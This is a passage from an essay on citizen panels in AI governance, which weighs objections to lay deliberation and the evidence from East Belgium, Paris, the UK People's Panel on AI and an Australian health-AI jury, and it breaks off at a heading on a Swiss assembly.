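Supporters of citizen deliberation usually answer the competence objection by proposing that citizens settle values and experts settle facts. This division is easier to describe than to maintain in practice. Steingrüber and Baum break a decision about what an AI system may do into three steps: identify the reasons that bear on a case, measure how strong each one is, and combine them into a verdict. They suggest several ways for citizens and experts to share these steps. For example, citizens might list the reasons,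 and experts might then add missing ones or veto some. The two groups might also handle different kinds of case.

The experts in that scheme specialise in ethics rather than engineering, and they could claim to handle moral disagreement without a panel. One method, which Steingrüber and Baum take from the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, is to "maximise expected choiceworthiness". The decision-maker weights each moral view by how likely it is to be correct, scores every option under each view, and picks the option with the highest weighted total.

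Suppose one moral view rates the release of a model at 10 points and another rates it at −20, while both rate a delay at zero. With weights of 60% and 40%, release scores 6 − 8 = −2, so the rule favours delay. With weights of 70% and 30%, it scores 7 − 6 = 1, so the rule favours release. Shifting the weights by ten percentage points reverses the decision, and moral philosophers disagree about the weights as well. The method is useful because it makes the value judgement explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights.

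Steingrüber and Baum worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a lowest common denominator, too thin to regulate an AI system. A citizen panel might agree unanimously that "companies should release only safe models," but that would not help a regulator decide which models to allow. If experts then fill in the details, they make most of the choices that the panel was supposed to make.

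Work that looks purely technical can also involve value judgements. For example, one model for charging electric cars may use the electricity grid very efficiently but leave drivers little choice about when they charge, while another wastes some capacity but lets them choose. An engineer could pick one without noticing that the decision is political. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, cite research on Dutch municipalities where civil servants introduced algorithms at their own discretion, without a policy decision by the government. Such algorithms, which include tools for detecting benefit fraud, can greatly affect people's lives.

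The same thing happens after a legislature has acted, as with the European Union's AI Act. The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications companies can follow to show that they comply with the law. In *From Technocracy to Democracy*, Unver questions whether such expert-driven tools can make up for the democratic deficit in AI governance. Companies also have a motive to blur the line. In a piece for Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann urges the public to resist attempts to present corporate decisions as purely technical.

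These examples do not show how often the division fails, and most concern everyday uses of AI rather than frontier models. They still pose a problem for both sides. If value judgements keep arising during technical work, a single panel at the start will miss most of them, while a standing panel would cost more and its members would gradually become specialists. But if everything is left to experts, they will make those judgements too, often without anyone noticing.

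### Blind deference

Lafont's main objection is to letting mini-publics take binding decisions without ratification by the wider public, however competent their members are. On her view, citizens govern themselves only when they can justify the laws they must obey to one another, using reasons that everyone could accept. Even a wise law falls short if most people have never had the chance to accept or reject the reasons for it. A binding panel would require everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose and cannot remove. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) replies to critics by distinguishing political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference, so publishing more information would not necessarily answer the whole objection.

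One defence of binding citizen panels is that they make better decisions, as Landemore argues from the diversity of their members. Lafont replies that someone who cares only about the quality of decisions has no reason to insist on a cross-section of citizens. Including foreigners might add diversity, and excluding people with strong prior opinions might add impartiality, which is why courts exclude them from juries. On a complex subject, trained experts might do better still. The group that best mirrors the population is very unlikely to always be the group that decides best. And if a few hundred briefed citizens deserve more of a hearing than millions of unbriefed ones, it is hard to see why the millions should vote in elections.

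The other defence is that the members are like everybody else, so they decide as other citizens would have. Lafont accepts that they are ordinary people, unlikely to have hidden agendas. But if the country is divided, an accurate sample of it will be divided too. Suppose an assembly of 100 votes by 70 to 30 for a two-year pause in training larger models. A citizen who would have voted against the pause has no reason to think that the majority spoke for her, since 30 people heard the same evidence and voted against it. She could read the assembly's papers and decide which side she agrees with, but then she would be relying on her own judgement instead of trusting the panel's.

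Supporters of citizen deliberation cannot argue both that it is valuable because it changes members' minds and that those members speak for the public. The more deliberation changes their minds, the less they resemble the public.

Lafont also thinks that bypassing the public makes policy fragile. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a country where lenient sentencing works well until an offender who avoided prison commits a horrific crime, and politicians exploit the outrage. Pettit would put sentencing under a commission that includes experts and a cross-section of the public. Lafont answers that European countries resist calls for the death penalty because most of their citizens have a settled view against it, which no commission could supply. Similarly, if a panel imposed long AI safety tests and a rival country then took the lead in AI, a politician could easily campaign against tests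 whose purpose most voters had never heard explained.

Landemore also defends lottery-chosen bodies as democratic in their own right. A fair lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, whereas elections favour people with ambition, money or connections, and voters also defer to the winners. The comparison is partly fair, since few voters could say how their representative would set a threshold for dangerous capabilities, and many people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither main party on AI. But voters can vote out a government whose AI policy they detest, and people who aren't selected in a lottery have no comparable control over those who are.

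Another reply, *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so that the public could examine any bill before it became law. Citizens would then defer much less blindly, largely because elected politicians could block the chamber chosen by lot. Political theorists have also attacked Lafont's standard itself. *Democracy without Shortcuts* (Vrydagh, 2020) surveys ten scholars' responses to her book, and a recurrent complaint in the debate is that no real state wins every citizen's endorsement of every law. That is true, but a standard that no state fully meets can still be used to judge which arrangements come closer to it.

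The simplest reply is that mini-publics on AI almost always advise rather than decide. Lafont accepts this and recommends several uses for advisory panels. In what she calls a contestatory use, a panel disagrees with majority opinion after deliberating, which gives the minority a reason to ask for the question to be reconsidered. In a vigilant use, the panel agrees with the majority, but government policy differs from what both want. For example, most Americans already think AI development is moving too fast, but a government might dismiss this view by saying they have not considered the downsides of slowing down. That would be harder to argue if a panel studied the downsides and still wanted a slower pace. The public would also learn something if the panel changed its mind.

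The anticipatory use she describes fits AI safety best. A panel studies an issue on which most people have no opinion yet and alerts them to anything that could affect their rights or wellbeing. Her example is gene editing, which has unpredictable consequences and stakes the public may not know about. All these uses depend on people hearing about the panel and knowing roughly how it works, because an obscure report cannot start a public debate. A minister who announces that "the people have spoken" is asking the public to defer to the panel almost as much as if its decisions were binding.

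Opponents who would leave AI safety to experts should be wary of using this argument, because Lafont's *A militant defence of democracy* also criticises "expertocratic shortcuts". Citizens who must accept the judgement of a regulator or a company's safety team are deferring to people they did not choose. Lafont allows that the public may not need an opinion on low-stakes technical matters, but decisions about releasing a frontier model, though technical, do not have low stakes.

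### Whether existing institutions are enough

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich comes closer to defending existing institutions. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he opposes calls to involve more people, more deeply, in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. He argues that such participation lacks a sound basis, duplicates existing governance, uses up resources in ways that cause injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompted the calls.

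The argument about legitimacy depends on when people are entitled to demand democratic control. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, report three conditions that could justify its burdens: coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, and involvement in a system of social cooperation. States meet all three, but Himmelreich holds that AI systems do not meet them on their own. If a court uses software to help decide who gets bail, the coercion comes from the court, which already answers to the law and, through it, to voters. He would have democratic institutions make the broad decisions, such as setting performance standards, and leave detailed ones, such as choosing training data, to developers.

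Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts now rely on it. Wielinga and Buijsman add that social networks and search engines could not have such pervasive effects without their algorithms, so it makes little sense to attribute those effects only to the institution around them. Steingrüber and Baum are more cautious about claims of coercion. They argue that an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce people who can easily use a different assistant or go to the shop, and that a government could prevent much of the problem by making sure people have a choice of systems.

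Switching to a competitor's product would not protect anyone from a catastrophe such as an epidemic that a model had helped to start, so the claim that AI has no pervasive effect of its own is weakest for frontier models. Himmelreich published the article, which concerns AI in general, in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT.

This reply does not defeat the redundancy objection. If a danger is pervasive, public authorities should control it, but parliaments already control aviation and nuclear power without consulting a citizens' jury. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that a system would not dominate citizens if an elected government had ordered its use, although it could still oppress groups whose views the government had ignored. But existing institutions make a panel redundant only if they take the decisions themselves. At present, companies set most of the thresholds for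 frontier models, so the objection supports legislation at least as much as it counts against panels. It also counts against panels that companies run in place of public rules. *Power to the People?* (2022), which is more sympathetic to participation, also argues that exercises convened by private actors cannot replace democratic politics.

The burden on participants is a weaker objection to mini-publics than to open participation. Himmelreich fears that the most marginalised people lack the time, money and connections to take part, so that participation favours everybody else. Selection by lot, with quotas and payment, partly addresses this, although many processes do not pay their members. A panel of 40 also takes far less of the public's time than consulting everyone a system affects.

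The article ends by calling for more democratic quality in the administrative and executive parts of government, and Maas and Moreno Inglés note that its author favours a deliberative approach to governing AI. An AI regulator could pursue that aim by convening a mini-public before setting a threshold, with an elected legislature able to overrule the result. But if the regulator could ignore the panel's report, the panel would cost money without adding any democratic control.

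## The case that lay input counts only when authorities must answer it

Some critics argue that the competence of a panel's members and the fairness of the lottery hardly matter if a regulator can ignore the panel's report. They agree with opponents of lay panels that many of these exercises are pointless, but they want to fix this by making authorities answer the panel. The argument comes from disputes over poor neighbourhoods in American cities in the 1960s.

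### Why Arnstein called consultation tokenism

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for run-down urban areas. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the result. She did not count the bottom two (manipulation and therapy) as participation, because their purpose is to "educate" or "cure" the people taking part. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give citizens real power.

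Arnstein classed consultation as tokenism because nothing assures people that officials will take their views into account. She called asking for people's views a legitimate step towards participation, but a sham when officials go no further. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials wrote a grant proposal without the residents, then asked a large and mostly hostile meeting for a show of hands on each part of it, such as whether people favoured a health clinic. The officials could then say that the neighbourhood had taken part in planning.

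Arnstein also thought that consultation produced bad information. In repeated surveys, poor mothers said they wanted "tot-lots", small playgrounds for young children. Most of the women did not know what else they could have, so they asked for something small that they might get. She suggested that if they had known free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower.

A mini-public would probably avoid that mistake, since its members spend days learning about the options. But most mini-publics would still rank no higher than placation, which lets citizens advise indefinitely but leaves officials the right to judge the advice. On Arnstein's scale, even an excellent report counts as tokenism if a minister may ignore it.

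The ladder measures power, but people sometimes have influence without power. In Denver, planners wanted to offer residents consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Consultation changed the programme because the planners were willing to listen, and residents with less receptive planners had no other means of influence.

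Arnstein's examples of real power mostly involve organised groups. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to campaign against the city's grant application unless they could revise it. They rewrote the section on participation, won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and obtained more than $20,000 a month for their own organisers and technicians. Forty strangers chosen by lottery for a citizens' panel have no such organisation behind them and usually disband once they have reported. They can't force authorities to reply, so the duty to reply has to be in the rules before they meet.

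### Participation-washing in AI

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues applied a similar criticism to AI. They warned of "participation-washing" and distinguished three forms of participation. Participation as work includes labelling images or solving the puzzles that websites use to screen out bots, often without knowing that this improves an AI system. Participation as consultation happens when designers invite people to a workshop or a short project. Participation as justice means a long-term partnership that benefits both sides.

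Consultation tends to stay shallow, in their account, because trade secrets and costs discourage companies from building longer relationships. Making consultation compulsory does not necessarily help. Some cities require workshops before they grant a building permit, but developers' experts can hold the workshop without considering what people say. A legal duty to answer a panel could likewise become a formality.

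AI adds its own difficulty because a company makes money by selling one system in many settings, but the people it consulted belonged to only one of them. Nurses might help design a tool for their hospital, and the company might then sell it to insurers without consulting anyone else. Sloane and colleagues argue mainly from experience in other fields, such as urban planning and international development, and do not estimate how often participation-washing happens in AI.

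Later work has developed the criticism. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) connects the three forms to Arnstein's ladder, while *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) relays warnings that companies can co-opt participatory work and that including people is not the same as letting them participate. Kyi and colleagues go furthest, proposing "consent assemblies" that would make decisions rather than give advice. A group selected by lot would hear from the various interests, then decide whether, and on what conditions, the wider population consents to a use of its data, such as training a generative model. Arnstein would probably have called that delegated power. So far the proposal is a design exercise with imagined cases, and nobody knows how a company would respond if an assembly refused consent.

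Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* reports that James Scott, an adviser in the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, told a conference that public engagement is often superficial and comes after the key decisions. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said she knew of no existing consultation process that gave the public a meaningful voice on technologies such as AI.

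### What deliberation adds to consultation

Arnstein wrote before the modern citizens' jury existed, and defenders of mini-publics can fairly say that deliberation differs from the surveys and public meetings she had in mind. But not all of their reasons concern power.

Participants in a mini-public learn about the issue and weigh trade-offs. This deals with the problem of the mothers who asked for playgrounds, and it makes the advice more useful to anyone who wants it. But it doesn't give the mini-public any more power, because a minister can still ignore well-informed advice.

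Citizen panels also give reasons, which a poll result lacks. If a panel says that outsiders should test new models because companies have a motive to play down dangers, a company can dispute the motive or show that outsiders already run the tests, and everyone else can judge the reply. This too mainly improves the input. It puts pressure on an authority only if the authority has to reply, because otherwise it can avoid an argument it might lose by staying silent.

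The ability to reframe the question is closer to power. Helena Hollis of Connected by Data, which organised the People's Panel on AI, argues that only some people feel able to answer when asked what AI can do, but anyone can answer when asked what sort of life they want and how AI could support it. Pfeffer, in *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, argues that whoever sets an assembly's agenda holds substantial power, so members who can change the agenda take over some of that power. But if a panel asked about safeguards for a release replies that the release should not go ahead, the company can acknowledge the reply as input on safeguards and proceed anyway.

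Finally, members may return later to check what the authority did. This comes closest to giving them power, because a minister who expects to face the same people in a year has a reason to keep promises or prepare a justification for breaking them. The members still cannot compel anyone to act, and the meetings need funding.

### Telling a panel from a consultation

These arguments suggest some questions that a reader can put to any panel, often before it has met.

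| Question | A good sign | How an authority can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the decision still open? | The panel reports before the authority drafts its law or rule | It settles the main choice and asks about details |
| Who set the question? | Members can choose it or rewrite it | It treats their new question as outside the remit |
| Did the authority promise a formal response? | It must answer each recommendation and give reasons | It "welcomes" the report, or says the policy already exists |
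| Is there a deadline? | The rules fix a date in advance | It replies once the subject has left the news |
| Does anyone follow up? | Members or an independent body review progress in public | It lists meetings and plans instead of changes |

*After the assembly*, a guide from DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, recommends a public progress report after three months and then every six months.

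Good answers to these questions do not prove that a panel had influence. An authority might reply on time to every recommendation and refuse them all, and the residents of Denver got what they wanted without any of these guarantees. The questions help establish whether the authority would face any consequences for ignoring the panel.

A European Commission panel on "democratic resilience" had few such guarantees. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states discussed topics including AI and made 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy. The Commission said that these would inform its work and build on its European Democracy Shield. It had presented the Shield, its main framework, in November 2025, before the panel reported. Saying that the recommendations will inform its work does not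 commit the Commission to accepting, rejecting or explaining anything.

### East Belgium's duty to respond

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, or East Belgium (Ostbelgien), has about 77,000 inhabitants and a parliament with powers over education and health. In February 2019, that parliament passed a decree creating a permanent citizens' dialogue. Niessen and Reuchamps, two of the fourteen experts who proposed the model, reproduce the decree in English in *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens' Assembly* (2019).

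A Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former participants, chooses a topic, words the question and selects the experts. It then convenes a citizens' assembly of 25 to 50 residents aged 16 or over. The assembly decides by consensus, or by a four-fifths majority if consensus fails. Parliament then has to do the following:

1. A parliamentary committee hears the recommendations in public and discusses them with the assembly's delegates and the responsible ministers.
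2. The committee and the ministers write an opinion saying whether and how to carry out each recommendation. They must justify every rejection separately.
3. The committee presents this opinion at another public session and discusses it with the assembly's members.
4. Within a year of that session, the committee meets in public again to report on progress. The Citizens' Council monitors the work in the meantime.

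Parliament does not have to adopt an assembly's recommendations. Clarenne, in *The German-language citizens' dialogue from a legal perspective*, notes that the decree gives assemblies new procedural rights in relation to parliament but no decision-making power. The 2019 text sets no deadline for the committee's opinion, and the one-year limit starts only once the committee has delivered it. Parliament received the sixth assembly's recommendations, on emotional skills in schools, in November 2024 and adopted its final report in March 2026, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss II* file.

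Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues (2024), in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, studied how politicians responded to the recommendations of the first two assemblies, both of which ended in 2022. They examined parliament's final reports on the assemblies and attended their meetings.

| Response | Care | Inclusive education |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2 | 6 |
| Support with minor changes | 3 | 4 |
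| Support with major changes | 4 | 7 |
| "Exists already" | 4 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 13 | 31 |

Politicians supported 26 of the 44 recommendations at least in part, but they made major changes to 11 of those, sometimes changing the aim. The assembly on care, for instance, wanted several types of nursing course, with easy transfers between them, to attract more students. The government and parliament replied that they could not act without the other language communities and that quality might suffer. They proposed instead to lower the entry barriers for people who already held a more basic care qualification. Some of the recommendations that politicians supported in full matched reforms already under way, so these may be cases of congruence, where policy agrees with a panel but the panel did not cause it.

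The duty to respond did not guarantee a serious conversation either. Some members of the Citizens' Council met an elected official about combining nursing courses with work, found the official ill-prepared and unwilling to engage, and resigned. At the next parliamentary session, politicians accused them of giving up. Afterwards, politicians began inviting the council to committee meetings more often. Gebauer and colleagues saw no comparable discontent over the second assembly's report, even though it drew nine refusals.

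People may well accept a refusal more readily after a proper discussion, and supporters of the model would count that as a success. But people would probably also accept it more readily if the meetings mainly soothed them, so members' satisfaction is weak evidence of influence.

In some ways, the citizens had less control in practice than they had formally. Assembly members relied heavily on the moderator and on the permanent secretary, a parliamentary employee who shortlisted experts based almost entirely in East Belgium. Members received no briefing on what the Community had the power to do or on its existing policies. That probably explains some of their recommendations for things that already existed, although pandemic interruptions also contributed.

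Supporters point to practical results. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in full or in modified form, including relatives' councils in care homes and scholarships for nursing students. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) adds a ban on smartphones in schools. An assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group argued for a total ban, and the total ban took effect in 2025. However, The Brussels Times' *Belgium to enforce nationwide school ban on mobile phones this term* reports that schools across Belgium banned phones from the 2025–26 school year. The assembly may have helped to advance the idea, but East Belgium might well have had a ban anyway.

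Parliament has since amended the decree. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the decree now provides for about one assembly a year, because staff and the Citizens' Council could not keep up with the follow-up from several at once. It also requires at least one topic to come from parliament's leadership. The Citizens' Council can choose from three proposals, according to the regional broadcaster BRF, and all the parties supported the changes.

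The new rule on topics gives politicians more say over the question, which Velghe and colleagues think needs watching. It may also make an assembly more likely to report while the decision is still open. In a 2017 trial, twenty citizens spent a weekend discussing early childhood policy, and the government then published a plan it had already prepared. That is less likely when the topic comes from parliament's forthcoming agenda, provided politicians do not use the rule to keep awkward subjects away from the assembly.

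### The Paris citizens' bill

The permanent Paris Citizens' Assembly has 100 members. They can question elected officials, city staff and experts, and submit proposals to the city council on anything within the city's powers. According to the City of Paris (2025), the group that worked from July 2023 to June 2024 chose garden streets as one topic, and the city's executive gave it a second, apparently homelessness.

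The working group on homelessness arrived at 43 recommendations. DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* describes how the group went through them one by one, asking what was possible and how soon. After some long and occasionally tense discussions about what to merge or drop, 20 recommendations went into a bill. The full assembly debated and amended the bill, then approved it unanimously. Two members presented it to the city council, and members also talked to all the political parties. The council adopted it in July 2024.

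Chwalisz, in *From Recommendations to Implementation*, calls the Paris bill the first legislation written by a citizens' assembly that a major political body passed directly. Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext and wrote the paper for an essay series on democratic legitimacy for AI, so it is an advocate's account. The main innovation was that assembly members worked with politicians and civil servants on the final text, so they heard practical objections while they could still rewrite the bill. In many other assemblies, officials take months to respond and then pass the recommendations to civil servants who took no part in the discussion.

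This resembles partnership on Arnstein's ladder because the two sides negotiated, although the council could still have voted the bill down. But joint drafting makes refusals harder to see. When East Belgium's parliament refuses a recommendation, it has to say so publicly and explain why, whereas the bill adopted in Paris doesn't show which of the original 43 recommendations proved impractical, which the group merged with others, and which officials simply didn't want. The unanimous approval at the end also doesn't show how much the members had already conceded.

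A parliament could use the Paris method for an AI law, for example by having assembly members and officials draft rules on reporting dangerous incidents. The method would be harder to use for the release of a particular model, because no elected council currently votes on such releases.

### Whether binding powers weaken elected government

Neither model binds elected politicians to accept what citizens recommend. Some supporters of citizen power would make the recommendations binding, which raises the objection that voters cannot remove a panel. Politicians could also blame a binding panel for a bad AI law after it had disbanded. Pfeffer points out that members of climate assemblies need not worry about re-election, which may help them address problems that politicians avoid. It also means that nobody can punish them for a bad decision.

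Arnstein took such objections seriously. She listed arguments against community control, including that it costs more, fragments public services, conflicts with professional standards and lets opportunists take over. She answered that everything else had failed the people concerned. She quoted Adam Walinsky on Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor district of New York with 450,000 residents, which needed a lawsuit to get its first member of Congress in 1968. Its residents had always had elected representatives, but those representatives had done little for them.

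That reply is strongest for people whom elections leave out, and it applies only partly to AI. Someone in Kenya cannot vote out an American government that allows a dangerous release, so American elections do not protect them, but neither would a binding panel of Americans.

A duty to answer avoids most of the objection, because the elected body still decides and has to defend its decision. BRF reports that José Grommes, a member of East Belgium's parliament, argued that the citizens' dialogue is not simply a request programme and that politicians must be open about where compromises are necessary. Voters learn more about a government that has to explain its refusals than about one that can ignore a report. Another option is to put politicians on the panel. Niessen and Reuchamps describe a model that the Brussels regional parliament adopted in December 2019, in which 15 of its members sit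 with 45 randomly selected residents to draft recommendations. The politicians can't later claim that they never heard the arguments, though they may dominate the discussion.

The objection is weaker when a panel's decision would bind a company. Nobody elected the executives who decide whether to release a frontier model, so a panel with a veto would take power from them, not from voters. The panel would still not be accountable to the public, but a legislature could reduce that problem by creating the veto in law, limiting its scope and keeping the right to repeal it. If the company set up the panel voluntarily, it could presumably abolish the veto after the panel used it.

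## What panels on AI have produced: the evidence on lay competence

One way to judge whether lay people are competent to advise on AI is to read their recommendations. Three panels have published theirs in full, on questions of very different breadth. The People's Panel on AI in Britain reviewed a week of debate about AI in general. A citizens' jury in Australia considered the use of AI to detect and diagnose disease. An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland discussed AI at large and chose its own priorities. Researchers or campaigners organised all three, whereas public authorities convened the panels in Belgium, Ireland and Taiwan. The three reports are therefore better evidence of what citizens can say than of whether governments listen to them.

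### The People's Panel on AI

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023 was invitation-only and mostly about frontier AI. The AI Fringe, a separate programme of events in London, ran alongside it with a wider range of speakers and subjects. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, added a panel of citizens to bring "substantive citizen voices" into the debate on AI safety. Its *People's Panel on AI* traces the idea to a podcast about citizens' juries and Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small group of voters studies a ballot measure and reports to the rest of the electorate. Computer Weekly calls the panel experimental and partly a response to the summit's narrow focus.

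The organisers invited 4,123 people from a list of those who had already shown interest in this kind of exercise. Of these, 490 were willing to take part, the organisers chose 12, and 11 turned up. Nearly half had degrees. About 12% of those invited said yes, compared with roughly 2% of people sent unsolicited letters in Australia and Switzerland, which gives some idea of how keen the people on the list were.

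The members first met online for two hours. The following week, from 31 October to 3 November, they were in London, where they attended Fringe events, tried out generative AI tools, talked one to one with scientists and followed the news from Bletchley. Facilitators from Hopkins Van Mil, a public engagement firm, ran the discussions. The first day was a half-day, and the members presented their conclusions at 1.30 pm on the last, so they had closer to three full days than the four the OECD recommends.

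Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists their seven recommendations, which in shortened form were:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the global south represented.
2. A British system of governance in which experts and industry supply evidence, and government and citizens then work with them on decisions.
3. Efforts to make people more aware of AI's risks and opportunities, at school, at home and at work.
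4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into.
5. A continued national conversation on AI, for which the panel itself should stay in being.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
7. Transparency from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that protects intellectual property but opens when something goes wrong.

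The members' reason for the fifth is hard to dismiss. Citizens already serve on juries, where the state trusts them with decisions that can change someone's life. But a panel on AI has to decide what the rule should be, while a criminal jury usually decides what happened in one case and gets the law from a judge.

On the last morning the panel also reviewed the summit and the Fringe. Members were glad that the summit's declaration had acknowledged the importance of AI safety, and they liked the comparisons with nuclear power and airlines. They wanted more on climate change, on the power that technologists hold, and on the harm that AI is already doing through social media. They also asked for "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". This was the closest they came to the summit's own subject, but it was not among the seven recommendations. Privacy,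 which they had asked about on the first day, was also missing.

### What the evaluation could and could not show

An independent evaluator surveyed 13 stakeholders, 10 of whom strongly agreed that the process was credible. Even if the 13 had been a random sample of everyone with a professional interest in AI, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 46% to 95%. They were also presumably well disposed, since they were interested enough in the panel to answer questions about it. The result shows that some informed people found the exercise credible, which is encouraging for a first attempt. It doesn't show what a sceptical minister or an engineer at a frontier company would have thought, and only about 20 people attended the final session.

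The evaluation also found that the recommendations were high-level, that their route to impact was unclear, and that organisations might cherry-pick the ones they liked. For instance, an AI company could praise the call for greater public awareness without mentioning the training fund that employers would pay for. The closing session somewhat encouraged this, because Davies asked the audience whether there were any recommendations they could commit to championing. That is a sensible way to find supporters, but it leaves unpopular recommendations without any, whereas a formal response would have had to address all seven.

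The panel also had only 11 members. If one in ten people has a particular worry about AI, a random group of 11 has a 31% chance of including nobody who shares it, compared with about 1.5% for a group of 40. The absence of a worry from the panel's discussion is therefore weak evidence that few people have it. The members came from a list of interested people and were relatively well educated, so they probably coped better with the material than 11 randomly chosen people would have. Their success shows that some lay people can follow a week of debate on AI and agree on a coherent response, but not that most could.

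### What became of the panel

In December 2023, panel members opened an ethics conference held by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. Three of them also joined a session with more than 40 people from 11 businesses in finance, healthcare and utilities. At a follow-up event in March 2024, Connected by Data (2024) reported that the process and its results were "still having a ripple effect on discussions about policy making". The speakers, who all had reason to want the panel to have influence, were the host, three panel members, a director of the firm that had facilitated the panel and three members of its advisory group.

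Connected by Data's pages on the panel record no reply from the British government to the seven recommendations. The organisers would probably have publicised one, although officials may have read the report without saying so. The later contact with government that the pages record was in November 2024, when officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked a successor panel about early designs for a "digital centre of government", a subject only distantly related to frontier AI.

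The successor panel advised Public Voices in AI, a research programme that ran from April 2024 to March 2025. According to UKAIRS's *How to build the AI-enabled society that different members of the public want*, the researchers surveyed more than 3,500 people in Britain and more than 4,000 AI researchers worldwide, and reviewed over 300 studies of public attitudes. The panel, called the People's Advisory Panel, had six members and met online between July 2024 and February 2025 to comment on this work, according to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*. Three of the six appear to have sat on the 2023 panel. All six had previously taken part in public engagement on AI, and the organisers recruited them by inviting applications, so the group was closer to an experienced advisory committee than to a mini-public.

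The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* reports that this panel's advice led the programme to present the findings of its evidence review as a webtoon, a comic strip designed for phones. The influence is probably real, since the researchers themselves credit the panel. But it affected how a research project communicated, and the researchers had hired the panel for just that kind of advice.

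In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts*, five of the six members called on the government to inform the public about AI and asked why Britain had no national education programme when other countries did. They were particularly worried about schools using AI without enough thought for its effect on young learners. They also said that older people may fear losing human contact when a service adopts AI, and that trust in AI-driven healthcare may work differently in South Asian communities. The members knew these things from their own lives, and a specialist might overlook them.

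The recommendation to give the public a continuing voice on AI has fared less well. A later report, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*, still called for a permanent, properly resourced citizens' assembly on AI and society. That call is consistent with a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

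### The Australian jury on AI in health care

The Australian jury had a much narrower task. Its 30 members considered when, if ever, the health system should use AI to detect or diagnose disease (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024, *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*). The organisers wrote to 6,000 randomly selected households and received 109 eligible replies, a response rate of 1.8%. They excluded anyone who worked in AI development or a clinical job, then drew jurors by lot to match the population on gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Each juror received A$1,015. Eleven of the 30 (37%) had university degrees, compared with 26% of the population.

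The process took 18 days in March and April 2023. Jurors spent at least six hours online, most of them much longer, and then about 18 hours together in Sydney. They watched four expert talks of 10 to 15 minutes each and studied four cases of AI in medicine. They also learned about cognitive biases and practised asking critical questions. They questioned the experts in writing and later in person, and after ten days they listed what they still didn't know so the researchers could find material to fill the gaps. Two jurors fell ill before the final meeting, leaving 28.

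The jury made 15 recommendations, each supported by at least 24 jurors and 13 of them unanimously. A regulator could use several directly. The jury said developers seeking approval should state a system's purpose, performance, training data and flaws. Health workers should have training on a system before they use it with patients. Hospitals and others should have to report bad outcomes and misuse as well as benefits. To win approval, AI systems "must perform equal to or better than current standard health care practice".

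This last recommendation sets a threshold for acceptable risk, which is the kind of judgement that supporters of lay panels say the public should make. But it doesn't settle whether a tool should pass if it beats doctors on average but does worse than they do for a minority of patients. Suppose doctors detect 90% of cases of some cancer in every group, and a new tool detects 94% in most patients but only 80% in a minority who make up a tenth of the total. Overall, the tool detects 92.6%. The jury also recommended taking into account benefits and harms to underrepresented groups, which suggests that jurors would have objected to such a tool, but a regulator would have to write the rule.

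The jurors' disagreements are at least as good evidence of competence as their recommendations. One juror opposed making diverse training data mandatory, because a specialised dataset might serve people from a minority better. A developer building a skin-cancer tool for people with dark skin, for example, might do best to train it mainly on images of dark skin. The juror shared the others' concern for fairness but saw that the proposed rule could work against it. Two jurors raised a different doubt, about whether a right of access to health-care AI should extend beyond Australian citizens and residents.

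Some of the jury's recommendations also went beyond the evidence it heard. The question and case studies concerned screening and diagnosis, but many of the recommendations cover AI in health care generally. For instance, jurors encouraged the use of free and open source software because they thought the public should own the technology. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on these broader topics was more limited and that different case studies might have led to different judgements.

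### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

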